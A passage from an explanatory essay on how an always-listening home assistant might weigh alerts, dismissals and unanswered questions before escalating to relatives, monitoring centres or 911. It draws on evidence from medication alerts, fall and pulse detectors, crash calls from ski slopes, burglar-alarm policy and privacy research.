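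Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the 194 near-hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 alerts under standard practice. The university's review board had at first rejected the trial because the near-hard stop seemed so obviously better that withholding it from anyone would be unethical. Six months in, the board stopped the trial because four patients had not received a drug they needed on time. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days, though none of the four came to harm.

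That is one delay for about every 21 extra orders the alert deterred. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, which clinicians' behaviour over ten minutes doesn't show.

If people couldn't override the assistant, its decision would probably stand more often, including when the person is right. Some HIV patients need both drugs, and some people who shout in a kitchen have only burnt a finger. The hospital had a pharmacist who could release the order, but someone at home at three in the morning has nobody to appeal to unless the company pays for an operator. Doctors also couldn't unplug the hospital's ordering system, whereas a household may unplug an assistant that sends an ambulance after someone has clearly said they dropped a pan, and the assistant will then miss every later emergency.

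A near-hard stop could still suit a danger where delay does little harm. An assistant that has cut the power to an unattended hob could require someone to walk over and press a button before the hob comes back on. This would take a cook half a minute and confirm that somebody is there.

### What a dismissal can mean

Suppose the assistant hears a thud and a shout and asks whether everyone is all right, and someone replies, "Leave me alone." If the noise was a falling pan, the assistant raised a false alarm and should rate similar noises as less dangerous in future.

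But the speaker may have slipped, hurt a wrist and decided to deal with it alone. In that case the assistant detected a real fall and the person accepted the risk, so the override is evidence about their wishes, not about whether a thud indicates a fall. Doctors, too, can be right to override a correct warning. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022), pharmacists checked 40 egg-allergy warnings that doctors had overridden in two Saudi hospitals. Every warning was correct according to the software's rules, and 38 of the 40 overrides were also correct.

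The speaker may instead be annoyed by the fifth question of the evening and have answered without thinking. They may have misunderstood what they are cancelling, or be confused after a blow to the head. Someone else in the room may be forcing them to say it. If the assistant's log records all of these as "dismissed", developers who treat dismissals as false alarms will misclassify assaults.

### How learning from dismissals can hide real danger

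Developers will want to learn from dismissals because a home produces many of them. The earlier example had about 53 false alarms a year and one emergency every five years. Suppose the average alert starts with a 0.36% chance of being real, and the assistant lowers its estimate of danger by a twentieth after each dismissal. After about two dozen dismissals, the estimate drops below 0.11%, the illustrative threshold for asking a question. The assistant would stop asking within six months, when the next emergency is still years away on average.

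These dismissals are too few to justify such a change. Even if all 24 alerts were harmless, the true share of alerts that signal real danger could be as high as 12%. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.11%, the assistant would need about 2,700 harmless alerts in a row, which would take 50 years in this home.

Combining data from thousands of homes would solve the shortage but not the mislabelling. If people dismiss half of all real alerts, a model that treats every dismissal as a false alarm will estimate the probability of danger at half its true value. Developers could correct for this if people dismissed the same share of real alerts in every kind of emergency, but people with a head injury or an attacker in the room probably dismiss them more often than others. Suppose a heavy thud means danger 30% of the time, and people dismiss 90% of those real alerts. The model will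 estimate the probability of danger at only 3%, which is below the 4.8% at which sending help is better than silence. Once the assistant stops reacting to that thud, it also stops getting the responses that could correct the estimate.

At the Seoul hospital, what doctors did in the two days after an alert was far better evidence of its relevance than their immediate response. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in at least 155 of those cases the same patient got the same prescription within 48 hours. Going by the log, 7.7% of accepted alerts and 7% of overridden ones were relevant, so a system trained on those labels would have learned almost nothing about relevance. When Park and colleagues counted the repeat orders as overrides, 13 of the 21 alerts that doctors followed were relevant, compared with 15 of the 355 they overrode.

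### Reasons, mutes and audits

The assistant could ask people why they dismissed an alert, but hospitals have had poor results with this. Doctors in the Saudi hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts and had to choose a reason from a menu for each. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override", which is not a reason, for another 43.3%. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC".

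A home assistant might get better reasons for overrides than a system that uses forms, because saying "that was the television" is easier than filling one in, especially if the assistant asks once a month rather than after every alert. However, a reason from someone who is concussed or under threat is no more reliable than their dismissal of the alert.

Muting one type of alert for a limited time loses less protection than unplugging the assistant. If a household muted kitchen noises for an hour after each of its 53 false alarms a year, it would lose 53 hours of kitchen monitoring, or 0.6% of the total. If it unplugged the assistant in March, it would lose all monitoring for the rest of the year. The 0.6% understates the protection lost by muting, because people would mostly mute the kitchen while cooking, when burns and fires are most likely.

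European rules require speed warnings to come back on each time the driver starts the car. Some Mazdas similarly have a button that turns off lane assistance for one trip. Cox and colleagues found lane assistance left on in the permanent settings of nearly every Mazda, with or without the button, so their data can't show whether the button stops people from disabling the system permanently. They also couldn't tell how many drivers pressed it on every trip. A mute that ends too soon could irritate people as much as the alerts do.

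An audit can find real dangers among the alerts that people dismissed or muted. The General Motors cars kept detecting hazards while their warnings were off and recorded "phantom" alerts that the driver never received. A muted assistant could do the same if the household had agreed to it.

The audit would have to be large. With 10,000 homes like the one in the example, people would dismiss about 526,000 alerts a year. If they wrongly dismissed one in five of the 1,900 real alerts, a random sample of 1,000 dismissals would probably contain at most one of these mistakes, and finding ten would take about 14,000 reviews. Reviewers could find them faster by focusing on the alerts that the model rated most dangerous. They would still need to check some dismissals at random, because the model may have already learned to underrate sounds that signal real danger.

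An easier check is to ask the next morning whether anyone needed help after all. By then a concussion may have become obvious, or the person who made the threats may have left the house.

### "I'm fine" from four people

The simplest policy is always to obey an override. Suppose a thud and a shout in the kitchen suggest a 10% chance that someone needs help. The assistant asks, and someone answers "I'm fine." If 95% of people who don't need help would say this, how much the answer changes the 10% estimate depends on how many people who do need help would also say it. The shares below are guesses.

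| Emergency the assistant suspects | Share who would say "I'm fine" anyway | Chance of danger after the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A competent adult has had a fall | 5% | 0.6% |
| A child is hurt | 30% | 3.4% |
| An adult is concussed | 60% | 6.6% |
| Someone is under threat | 95% | 10% |

The rule works for a competent adult because the remaining risk is small and asking again would probably get the same answer. Even an adult who is hurt may have a right to refuse help, so the decision depends as much on consent as on probability.

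If the assistant suspects concussion, the risk stays above the 4.8% at which sending help is better than doing nothing. But it has gentler options than an ambulance. It could ask a question with a checkable answer, such as what the person was just doing, or it could go quiet, listen for slurred speech or another fall, and ask again in twenty minutes. An override is both an instruction and evidence, so the assistant can stop talking as told without concluding that the person is well. It still needs some reason to suspect concussion, such as a confused reply, because if it treated every "I'm fine" after a thud as a symptom, it would never accept a refusal.

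A child should be able to silence the alarm, but the assistant should not conclude from this that the child is safe. Children press buttons for fun, and may hide an injury because they were climbing somewhere forbidden. The 3.4% risk is too low to justify calling an ambulance but easily high enough to justify telling a parent, which does little harm if the child is fine.

If a person is being threatened, the assistant can learn nothing from their answer, and asking again could provoke violence. The assistant should go quiet at once so that it appears to obey. Whether it then contacts anyone should depend on what the person arranged beforehand. They could choose a harmless-sounding phrase that secretly signals for help, like the codes on some burglar alarms that seem to switch the alarm off but alert the monitoring company. This would fail if a violent partner helped set up the assistant and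 knows the phrase.

The attacker may also be the one who answers the warning. An assistant that always obeys an override would then let him cancel help for his victim. To obey only the victim, it would have to know who is speaking, and the live services that Feng and colleagues tested often misidentified the speaker.

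## From a question to an emergency call

If nobody answers when the assistant asks whether everyone is all right, it has to decide whether to ask again, contact a relative or call an ambulance, and how long to spend on each. Every step can give the assistant information it lacks, but also takes time that an injured person may not have.

| Step | What it can reveal | Usual delay | How it can fail |
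| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | A sound, jolt or lost pulse that may mean danger | Seconds to a minute | It misses the event or reacts to something harmless |
| Check-in | Whether anyone answers, and what they say | Seconds | The person is out of earshot, confused or under threat |
| Countdown | Whether anyone cancels | 20 to 35 seconds | Someone who is fine doesn't notice it |
| Chosen contact | Whether the person picks up the phone or had planned to go out | Minutes to hours | The contact is asleep or far away |
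| Monitoring centre | What a trained stranger hears on the line | A minute or more | Nobody speaks, or the operator misjudges the situation |
| Emergency service | What a crew finds at the door | Minutes | The address is wrong or every crew is busy |

The countdown times come from watches and phones on sale. The delays for the last three steps are rough estimates.

### Countdowns on watches and phones

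After a hard fall, an Apple Watch taps its wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and lets them call emergency services or dismiss the alert. According to Apple, the watch won't call by itself if it detects that the wearer is moving. If the wearer has been still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an alarm that gets louder, partly so that someone nearby can hear it. It then makes the call, plays a recorded message with the wearer's coordinates and notifies their emergency contacts.

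The call therefore goes out about a minute and a half after the fall. The movement rule probably prevents many calls when people trip and get up again. But someone with a broken hip can still move an arm, and if they are too confused to tap the screen, the watch will not call for help.

Apple's crash detection gives the owner less time to respond. If the owner doesn't answer an alert within 20 seconds, the device calls the nearest 911 centre with an automated message, the location and a callback number, according to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*.

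Apple warns that its watch cannot detect every fall and may mistake high-impact activity for one, but its instructions give no rate for either error. Tests of other fall detectors give a rough idea. *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (Brew, 2022) reports a test of another company's watch app, in which someone pushed 22 blindfolded volunteers onto crash mats. The app detected 77% of 226 falls. The volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 52, the researchers had tuned the app to each of them, and one author worked for the app's maker, so the app would probably do worse with frail people at home.

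*A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* followed 23 people at high risk of falling through a total of 2,070 days of daily life. Their phones detected 27 of 37 falls, or 73%, and raised a false alarm every 46 days, so 37.5% of the alerts were correct. That share is high only because the participants each fell about six or seven times a year. If someone who falls once in five years carried the same phone, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

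Detectors also miss falls more often in some groups than in others. *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that current devices do not accurately detect falls from wheelchairs, although 80% of wheelchair and scooter users who fall need help to recover.

### A watch that calls when the pulse stops

Google's Pixel Watch 3 can call emergency services if its wearer's heart seems to have stopped. In the Seattle area, about 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest if someone witnesses it, compared with 4% if nobody does. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) presents the watch as a substitute for a witness.

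The watch follows the pulse by shining light into the skin. It first looks for a sudden, large drop in the signal while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and additional lights and sensors check for a weak pulse. Together, these three checks should take less than a minute. If they all indicate that the pulse has stopped, the watch vibrates and shows an "I'm OK" button. The wearer can respond by tapping the button or deliberately moving their arm. A more noticeable prompt with sound follows, and after 35 seconds without any response the watch tries to make an emergency call. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so a 35-second wait lowers it by roughly 4% to 6%.

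Google designed its smartwatch's loss-of-pulse detection to keep false emergency calls rare, but each extra check is another chance to miss a cardiac arrest. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 years of use. The watch detected 67% of simulated arrests, in which the researchers stopped the blood flow to volunteers' arms.

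The false-call rate is based on a single call, so the data are consistent with anything from one false call in four years to one in more than 800 years. UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) reports that Jake Sunshine, one of the researchers, has since said that false calls were rarer after the launch than in the studies and that emergency services had not complained. But Sunshine works for Google and gave no figure.

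At one false call per wearer every 21.67 years, a million wearers would produce about 46,000 false calls a year. Suppose one wearer in 2,000 has an unwitnessed arrest each year. The watches would detect about 335 of those 500 arrests, so fewer than 1% of their calls would be real. If each detection raised the chance of survival from 4% to 20%, the watches would save about 54 lives a year, with roughly 860 false calls for each life saved. The true benefit is probably smaller, because a human witness can start chest compressions and a watch can't. Many people would still accept that trade, but it also affects dispatchers, who have to answer the false calls and didn't choose to buy the watch.

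A detector without such a strict limit would be unusable. *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* (Demirel, Akay and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with up to 97.1% accuracy and one false detection an hour. Someone who wore it continuously for a year would get almost 8,800 false detections. If they dismissed 15 out of every 16 prompts, about 550 false calls would still go out. Few people would keep responding that reliably to a prompt every hour.

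Nobody yet knows how well these detectors work in real arrests. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman et al., 2026) reports that developers have relied largely on simulated or deliberately induced arrests. It describes one spontaneous case, which can't establish a detection rate. Google doesn't intend its feature for people with existing heart conditions, who are among those most likely to need it. It also suspends the feature when a wearer travels to a region where it isn't available, so the watch doesn't detect a loss of pulse or place a call there.

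### What silence after a question means

In one of Google's studies, the watch showed 16 prompts, and responsive wearers cleared 15 of them. If a person without a pulse never responds, silence is about 16 times as likely during a cardiac arrest as without one. But 16 prompts is a small sample, so the true share of well people who stay silent could be anywhere from under 1% to 30%.

A question from a speaker in the kitchen is easier to miss than a vibration on the wrist. In the earlier kitchen example, about 3.5% of the assistant's alerts after a thud, a shout and silence were for real danger. Suppose that 80% of people in danger would not answer a question and the rest would call for help. How much an unanswered question raises the 3.5% depends on how often people who are fine would also not answer. The shares below are guesses.

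| What the assistant knows | Unhurt people who would not answer | Chance of danger after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is definitely within earshot | 5% | 37% |
| The television is very loud | 40% | 7% |
| The household is tired of questions | 50% | 5.5% |
| The back door has just closed | 80% | 3.5% |

With the illustrative numbers in the three-action example, a 37% chance of danger justifies calling an ambulance even if the assistant could ask again. At 7%, sending help is still better than giving up, but the assistant should first try another way of reaching the person, such as ringing their phone. If the back door has just closed, silence doesn't change the probability of danger, because someone in the garden is as unlikely to answer as someone in danger. The sound of the door is also a reason to lower the original 3.5% estimate, since it suggests that someone was well enough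 to walk out.

The assistant often won't know whether anyone is still in the room. Suppose an unhurt person has a 30% chance of having left and, if still there, answers 95% of the time. Silence then raises the chance of danger to only 8%.

Repeating the question in the same room would hardly help, because someone in the garden wouldn't hear it the second time either. After a second silence, the chance of danger would still be only about 9%. Two silences would raise it to about 92% if somebody was definitely within earshot and an unhurt person's chance of answering the second time didn't depend on whether they had answered the first. Finding out whether the room is occupied is therefore more useful than asking again. A camera or motion sensor could do this, and speakers in other rooms could reach people who had left.

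Even a device on the body can mistake silence for an emergency. Skiers have only seconds to reach a watch or phone under their clothing before it calls 911, and many don't know that it has called, according to Steamboat Pilot's *Skiers and riders might be calling 911 without even knowing*.

People can also arrange in advance for silence to signal danger. CNNMoney's *The smart home of tomorrow will call 911 for you* describes an app from Noonlight, an American safety company, for situations such as crossing a dark car park. The user holds down a button on the screen, and if they let go without entering a PIN, the app summons help. Silence is much better evidence here because the user is holding the phone, already feels at risk and knows what will happen if they don't respond. Dropping the phone or forgetting the PIN could still cause a false alarm.

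Noonlight also worked with a home camera that notified its owner if something seemed wrong and called for help if the owner didn't reply in time. That is closer to the assistant in the kitchen, and it has the same weakness, because people can miss the notification when their phones are in other rooms.

### Relatives, friends and parents

A relative may know things that the assistant cannot detect. A daughter may remember, for example, that her father goes to choir practice on Tuesdays. She may also have a neighbour's number, and her father may answer her call even if he has ignored the assistant.

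But she may also be asleep or in a meeting. If each contact has a 60% chance of seeing a message within five minutes, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of three contacts will see it in that time, provided that whether one misses it is unrelated to whether the others do. That may not hold if all three live in one house or sleep at the same hours. Contacts who see the message may also fail to act on it because each assumes that another has already gone round.

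Most devices on sale don't wait for a relative to reply before calling for help. An Apple Watch messages the wearer's emergency contacts after the emergency call ends. Alexa Emergency Assist, Amazon's paid service, notifies up to 25 people when a user calls its helpline and again when the call ends, according to Amazon's *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?*. Calling first makes sense for a fall or a cardiac arrest, where waiting ten minutes for a daughter to reply could be fatal. When the assistant has only a weak suspicion, such as when its question goes unanswered just after the back door closes, messaging the daughter first would do much less harm than sending an ambulance by mistake.

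Alexa Emergency Assist leaves the household to judge alerts about sounds. It can detect a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, and Amazon's company news site also lists breaking glass. Alexa then notifies the owner's phone, and the owner can play a recording of the sound, listen in through the device or press a button to reach an operator. This works if the owner is at the office and a teenager at home has burned some toast, but an owner who is unconscious in a smoky house can't respond to the notification.

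AI companies have begun to use a similar step for conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that alerted parents if their teenager's messages suggested a serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff reviewed cases before an alert went out. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be mistaken but did not give an error rate at launch.

The review matters because such crises are rare. Suppose a model screens a million conversations, 100 of which show a real crisis. It flags 90 of these and 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If reviewers remove 90% of the mistaken flags but also 10% of the correct ones, parents get 81 correct alerts and 100 mistaken ones. Almost half of the alerts are then correct, but reviewers have read about 1,000 harmless private conversations and dismissed nine real crises.

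An adult can choose a trusted friend for the assistant to alert, which avoids some of the problems with alerting parents. A parent may be the reason for the distress, and a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot. But a contact chosen two years ago may now be an ex-partner, so an assistant should occasionally ask whether its list of contacts is still right.

### A person between the device and 911

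A monitoring centre can talk to the user and decide whether an ambulance is necessary. Someone who tells an Echo to call for help through Alexa Emergency Assist reaches an agent from Rapid Response Monitoring Services, who can request police, fire or ambulance. The agent can see information the user entered beforehand, such as medical conditions, allergies and gate codes. Noonlight's operators also call 911, and they give the dispatcher a link to a web page with the case details.

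A monitoring centre for older people's alarm buttons can handle many calls that need no intervention. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* (Janovský, Maška and Hána, 2024) examined two years of alarms from 216 people in the Czech Republic, whose average age was 84. They set off 4,409 alarms, or about ten per person each year. Only 16.6% needed any intervention from the monitoring centre, while 55.3% were accidental and 11.5% were tests.

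If those devices had called emergency services directly, dispatchers would have received about six calls for each one that needed action. Users triggered 4,109 of the alarms by pressing a button, and the devices triggered only 300 by detecting a suspected fall, so most of the needless alarms came from button presses rather than faulty detection. An assistant that responds only to explicit requests would still need a way to cancel mistaken ones.

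A centre adds delay, because its operator must answer, speak to the user and then explain the situation to a public dispatcher. Talking to the user is worth the delay for a possible broken wrist. But in a cardiac arrest, two extra minutes would reduce the chance of survival by roughly 14% to 20%, so it is reasonable for Google's watch to call emergency services directly.

The centre also helps least when nobody speaks, because an operator who hears only a quiet kitchen cannot interpret the silence any better than the assistant can. The operator could judge it better if the assistant passed on a short recording of the original thud and shout and reported that someone had been talking in the room ten seconds earlier.

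### Crash calls from ski slopes

Apple's crash detection calls public dispatchers directly, so they have had to handle its false alarms from ski slopes. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports that after the iPhone 14 came out in 2022, the 911 centre in Pitkin County, Colorado, was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from four ski areas. In Routt County the number reached 40 on a busy day. Watches had already made 12 to 15 calls a day there the previous winter.

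The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports that Summit County, also in Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Dispatchers look into every one. They call back, and when nobody answers, as often happens, ski patrol goes to the coordinates. If each notification took a dispatcher only ten minutes, January's would have taken about 87 hours. Trina Dummer, the dispatch centre's interim director, told KUNC that the notifications were diverting essential resources from people who needed them.

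The burden can be worse in a small place. Cook County, Minnesota, has about 5,200 residents and one dispatcher on duty at a time, who is also responsible for the jail's inmates. An official there estimated that staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false crash calls, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

Crash detection was built for cars, and a ski slope produces many harmless jolts that resemble a crash. Apple told Summit County's sheriff that an update would reduce the automated emergency calls, but he told the Colorado Sun that he was still seeing as many as 20 a day. A phone can usually detect that it is on a ski slope, so Apple could require stronger evidence there, such as a minute without movement. That would delay help for a skier who was unconscious. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many of the automated calls led rescuers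 to an injured person who had no other way to get help.

### Burglar alarms and verified response

For decades, burglar alarm companies have used unanswered questions to decide when to call the police. When an alarm goes off, a monitoring station typically phones the property, then calls the police if nobody picks up or the person who does can't give the right code. But people usually set a burglar alarm when they go out, so an unanswered call to the house is almost no evidence of a burglary.

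Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020) report in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* that 94% to 99% of police responses to burglar alarms in the United States are to false alarms. These alarms make up 10% to 20% of all calls to the police. Each takes a dispatcher about 11 minutes and usually takes two officers 20 minutes. In the early 2000s, the total time equaled the work of 35,000 police officers.

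Calling a second number helps a little because it can reach the owner somewhere else. Seattle's false dispatches fell by 26% within a year after the city required two verification calls, according to Security Sales' *Seattle ECV Policy Cuts False Alarm Dispatches by 26%*. The city introduced new licensing rules at the same time, so the second call may not explain the whole drop.

Some cities went further and adopted *verified response*, under which police attend a burglar alarm only if someone, often a private guard sent to look, confirms signs of a crime. Salt Lake City introduced the rule in December 2000. Its police responded to 9,439 alarms that year and 898 the next, according to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*. Most of those 898 were panic, robbery and duress alarms, which people set off themselves and the rule did not cover. About 99% of these alarms were also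 false.

Elsewhere, among eight North American cities that gave Blackstone and colleagues data, the reduction in false alarms reaching police ranged from 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, to 97% in Milwaukee. Broomfield rarely fined anyone and let officers respond to unconfirmed alarms when they had time, so households had little reason to pay for a guard.

Verified response also seems to have freed police in Salt Lake City for other emergencies, though accounts differ on how much response times fell. Blackstone and colleagues found that the average response to the most urgent calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002, even though the city had fewer patrol officers. POP Center's *Excellence in Problem-Oriented Policing* (2001) reports a drop from five minutes to three for high-priority calls, and the police department's own summary reports a drop of nearly one minute.

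The evidence on burglary is weaker. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mixture of similar cities and estimated that it had 26% fewer burglaries a year than it would have had otherwise, but they do not claim that verified response caused the difference. Burglaries rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002 before falling, and the average from 2001 to 2016 was only about 5% below the 2000 figure. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the model's prediction that burglaries would have increased without the rule.

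Other cities had worse experiences, at least at first. *San Jose Police Reduce Alarm Response* reports that burglary rates in Fremont, California, rose by 14% in the year after the change, then dropped in 2007 and 2008. Nearby San Jose, where 98.4% of 12,450 alarm calls in 2010 were false (CBS San Francisco, 2011), adopted verified response and later abandoned it. *San Jose, Calif. Drops Verified Response Program After Spike in Burglaries* (Wolfe, 2019) describes it as the eleventh American city to drop the policy. That article appeared in an alarm-industry magazine, and the industry has a stake in the question, since new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62% after the change. Burglary also rises and falls for many other reasons, so none of these before-and-after comparisons is conclusive. Verified response clearly reduces needless police visits where cities enforce it, but it could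 either raise or lower burglary.

Los Angeles compromised by allowing each alarm owner two false alarms a year before requiring verification, as the Los Angeles Times' *New Burglar Alarm Policy Cuts Calls, Officials Say, but False Alarms Persist* reports. A dispatch centre could likewise trust each home assistant until it had used up its allowance of false alarms. A household with a faulty assistant would then bear more of the burden, but its one real emergency might come after the allowance had run out.

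In 2023, fewer than 4% of Seattle's roughly 13,000 burglar alarm calls led to an arrest or a crime report, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*. Since October 2024, police there have responded to an alarm company's call only if audio, video, an eyewitness or a panic alarm supports it. The company pays $115 for each false burglar alarm that officers attend.

Unlike a motion sensor, an always-listening assistant could supply such audio or video. It would have to pass on the recording itself, because police can't check a statement that the assistant is 80% sure of a break-in. Seattle's rule does not apply to medical alarms, and copying it for them would be dangerous because private guards typically take 6 to 15 minutes to arrive. A burglary victim who is out of the house can usually wait that long, but someone whose heart has stopped needs help sooner.

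### Why a chatbot can't simply call 911

A former dispatcher explains in an article for Police1, a news site for police officers, that general chatbots such as ChatGPT can't call or text 911. A chat service would have to find the right local 911 centre, but it often has no reliable address for its user, who may be in a hotel or hiding their location with a VPN. The dispatcher would also need a number to ring back, and the account may have only a throwaway email address. A model could also mistake song lyrics or a dark joke for a suicide note, and pranksters could try to get it to send police to someone else's house.

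A speaker that stays in one kitchen avoids some of these problems, because its owner can enter an address, a phone number and emergency contacts during set-up. The former dispatcher proposes a similar "safety profile" that chatbots could use with permission. An assistant in a pair of glasses would need a live location instead of a fixed address. Either device could still mistake a film for an assault.

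The former dispatcher prefers to put a crisis counsellor between a chatbot and 911. The chatbot would offer to connect the user and give the counsellor a short summary, and the counsellor would decide whether to talk, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. A simpler option is a button in the chat that dials 911 while the chatbot helps the user confirm their address. Both options depend on the user's cooperation, so neither would help someone who has already lost consciousness.

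Newer 911 systems can receive data as well as calls, and the article suggests a standard message for AI alerts. It would include the source, time, location, contact details and a confidence score. Each 911 centre would decide whether to accept such messages and how urgently to treat them. An alert about the kitchen could then arrive without tying up a phone line, but dispatchers could rely on the score only if every company's model were calibrated.

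## Privacy, consent and the right to be left alone

An always-listening assistant intrudes on a household by listening all the time and by occasionally acting on what it hears. Raising the intervention threshold reduces only the second intrusion, because the assistant still analyses every conversation even if it rarely intervenes.

With the illustrative values used earlier, asking after every alert averts about 17 units of harm a year and adds about 5 units of needless questions, a net benefit of 12. The assistant is therefore worth switching on only if a year of being listened to bothers everyone in the home by less than 12 units in total, the equivalent of 120 needless questions. Some families would hardly notice the microphone, but others would mind it by more than the 20 units a year that even a perfect detector would avert in this example, so no alert threshold would make the assistant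 worth switching on for them.

### Contextual integrity in the kitchen

Listening can seem wrong even if nobody misuses the recordings. One explanation, from Nissenbaum (2004) in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, is that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which cover what people reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which cover where the information may go next. For example, patients tell doctors about their bodies but not their salaries, and a doctor may consult a colleague about a patient's illness but may not tell the patient's employer.

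Later versions of the theory describe each flow by who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation, as with the thud and the shout.

| Flow from the kitchen | Does it fit what people expect at home? |
| --- | --- |
| A flatmate hears the shout and comes to look | Yes |
| The assistant analyses the sound and deletes it | Unclear, because few homes have had such a device |
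| The assistant tells an ambulance dispatcher that someone has fallen and isn't answering | Probably, if the person needs help |
| It also sends the ten minutes of argument before the fall | Mostly not, because the crew rarely needs it |
| The company uses the argument to target advertising | No |

The second row is a problem for the theory, which relies on existing norms and so gives little guidance where none have formed. Writing about passively listening assistants in *Use Case*, Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues argue that no conversation is simply "private". They also ask whether one conversation can belong to several contexts, and whether the people in it may disagree about which. A couple quarrelling over a hospital bill are talking about health, money and their marriage at once. The wife might be glad if the assistant messaged her sister, while the husband would consider it a betrayal.

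### A survey about sharing conversations

*Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) reports a January 2019 survey of 178 Americans. Each participant listened to about two minutes of a real conversation in a home, imagined being one of the speakers, and suggested services that an always-listening assistant could offer. Participants would not let the assistant use any of the conversation for 47% of the services, and would share only part of it for another 25%. About 30% of participants refused every service they had suggested, while 39% allowed all of them.

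Participants were most comfortable with services in which the assistant contacted someone for them, accepting ten of 17 suggestions (58.8%). This is only weak evidence that people would accept an assistant calling for help in an emergency, because the sample is small and the category includes texting a friend about running late as well as calling emergency services.

The refusals probably carry over better, because people who refused everything were often objecting to the listening itself. But nobody in the survey was in danger or had just come home from hospital after a fall, and some people would change their minds in those situations. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that people may accept not being asked first in an emergency, but they did not test this. Participants were less comfortable sharing conversations about relationships than about health, and an assistant that listens for violence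 would have to analyse many of the conversations people least want to share.

### Keeping the microphone on and the assistant quiet

A household might accept the listening but want to limit what the assistant does. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, tested separate controls for monitoring and intervention with a program called SpotMe. It tracked users' screens, speech and clicks while they explored a public dashboard about fatal police use of force. Users could switch off any of these inputs and choose whether SpotMe helped directly, asked first, or stayed silent unless they requested help.

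Nine of the 16 participants kept all three inputs on. Of those, five allowed direct help, three wanted SpotMe to ask first and one wanted silence. So four people let it use all three inputs but restricted what it did. The participant who chose silence still wanted it to speak up if they were going "completely wrong", and wanted it to ignore personal talk if their husband came into the room.

These choices are weak evidence of what people would choose at home, where the stakes are very different. Participants used the researchers' computer for about 90 minutes and looked at public data, so they gave up little privacy by leaving every input on. At home, the microphone would pick up their quarrels and phone calls, and someone who fell might not get help if the assistant stayed silent. The separate controls would still be useful. A family could forbid the assistant to speak unasked except about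 fire, choking and unanswered falls, much as that participant made an exception for serious mistakes.

SpotMe also logged the moments when it had decided to stay silent. Some participants had mistaken the silence for a delay before they saw the log. All 16 said that seeing these decisions helped them understand the program. A home assistant could keep a similar log, but an entry such as "raised voices, 8.14 p.m., no action" would itself be sensitive.

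### Alarms that people have and don't press

How older people use the alarms they already have is better evidence about danger at home. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 in and around Cambridge, England, for a year. They recorded 141 falls in which someone was alone, couldn't get up and had a pendant or call bell. In 113 of these falls (80%), the person did not use it to call for help. Falls in care homes and hospitals raise that figure, but it was still 68% in private homes and sheltered flats. In 38 falls the person lay on the floor for more than an hour, and in only one of those did they use the alarm to call for help.

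Some of them had refused help. One woman was wearing her alarm but didn't press it "for fear of being taken into hospital". Another person wanted to get up alone and found it annoying to need help. Others would have welcomed a rescue. One had left the pendant on a bedside table and lay on the floor all night, until a person delivering a newspaper heard them calling. Another person's pendant failed after a power cut, and one confused woman wrongly thought she had set hers off.

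Someone who doesn't press their alarm after a fall may therefore want to be left alone or may be unable to reach it, and Fleming and Brayne did not count how often each was the case. An assistant that called for help after every fall would get help to the person who couldn't reach the pendant, but it would also override the wishes of the woman who feared hospital. It would have to ask the person who fell to find out whether they wanted help.

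Some people avoid alarms because they worry about false calls. One woman refused a pendant because she thought it would keep going off accidentally. According to her daughter, she often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off in case she pulled the alarm cord by mistake. An Italian study, *Health Emergencies, Falls, and Use of Communication Technologies by Older People*, notes that older people often find alarms intrusive, especially at night, and forget to wear them. Nobody has to remember to wear a bedroom speaker, but many people would find it more intrusive than a pendant that does nothing until they press it.

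### Checking whether a refusal is a real choice

In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) considers when it is right to protect people from themselves, using the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he only might fall, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

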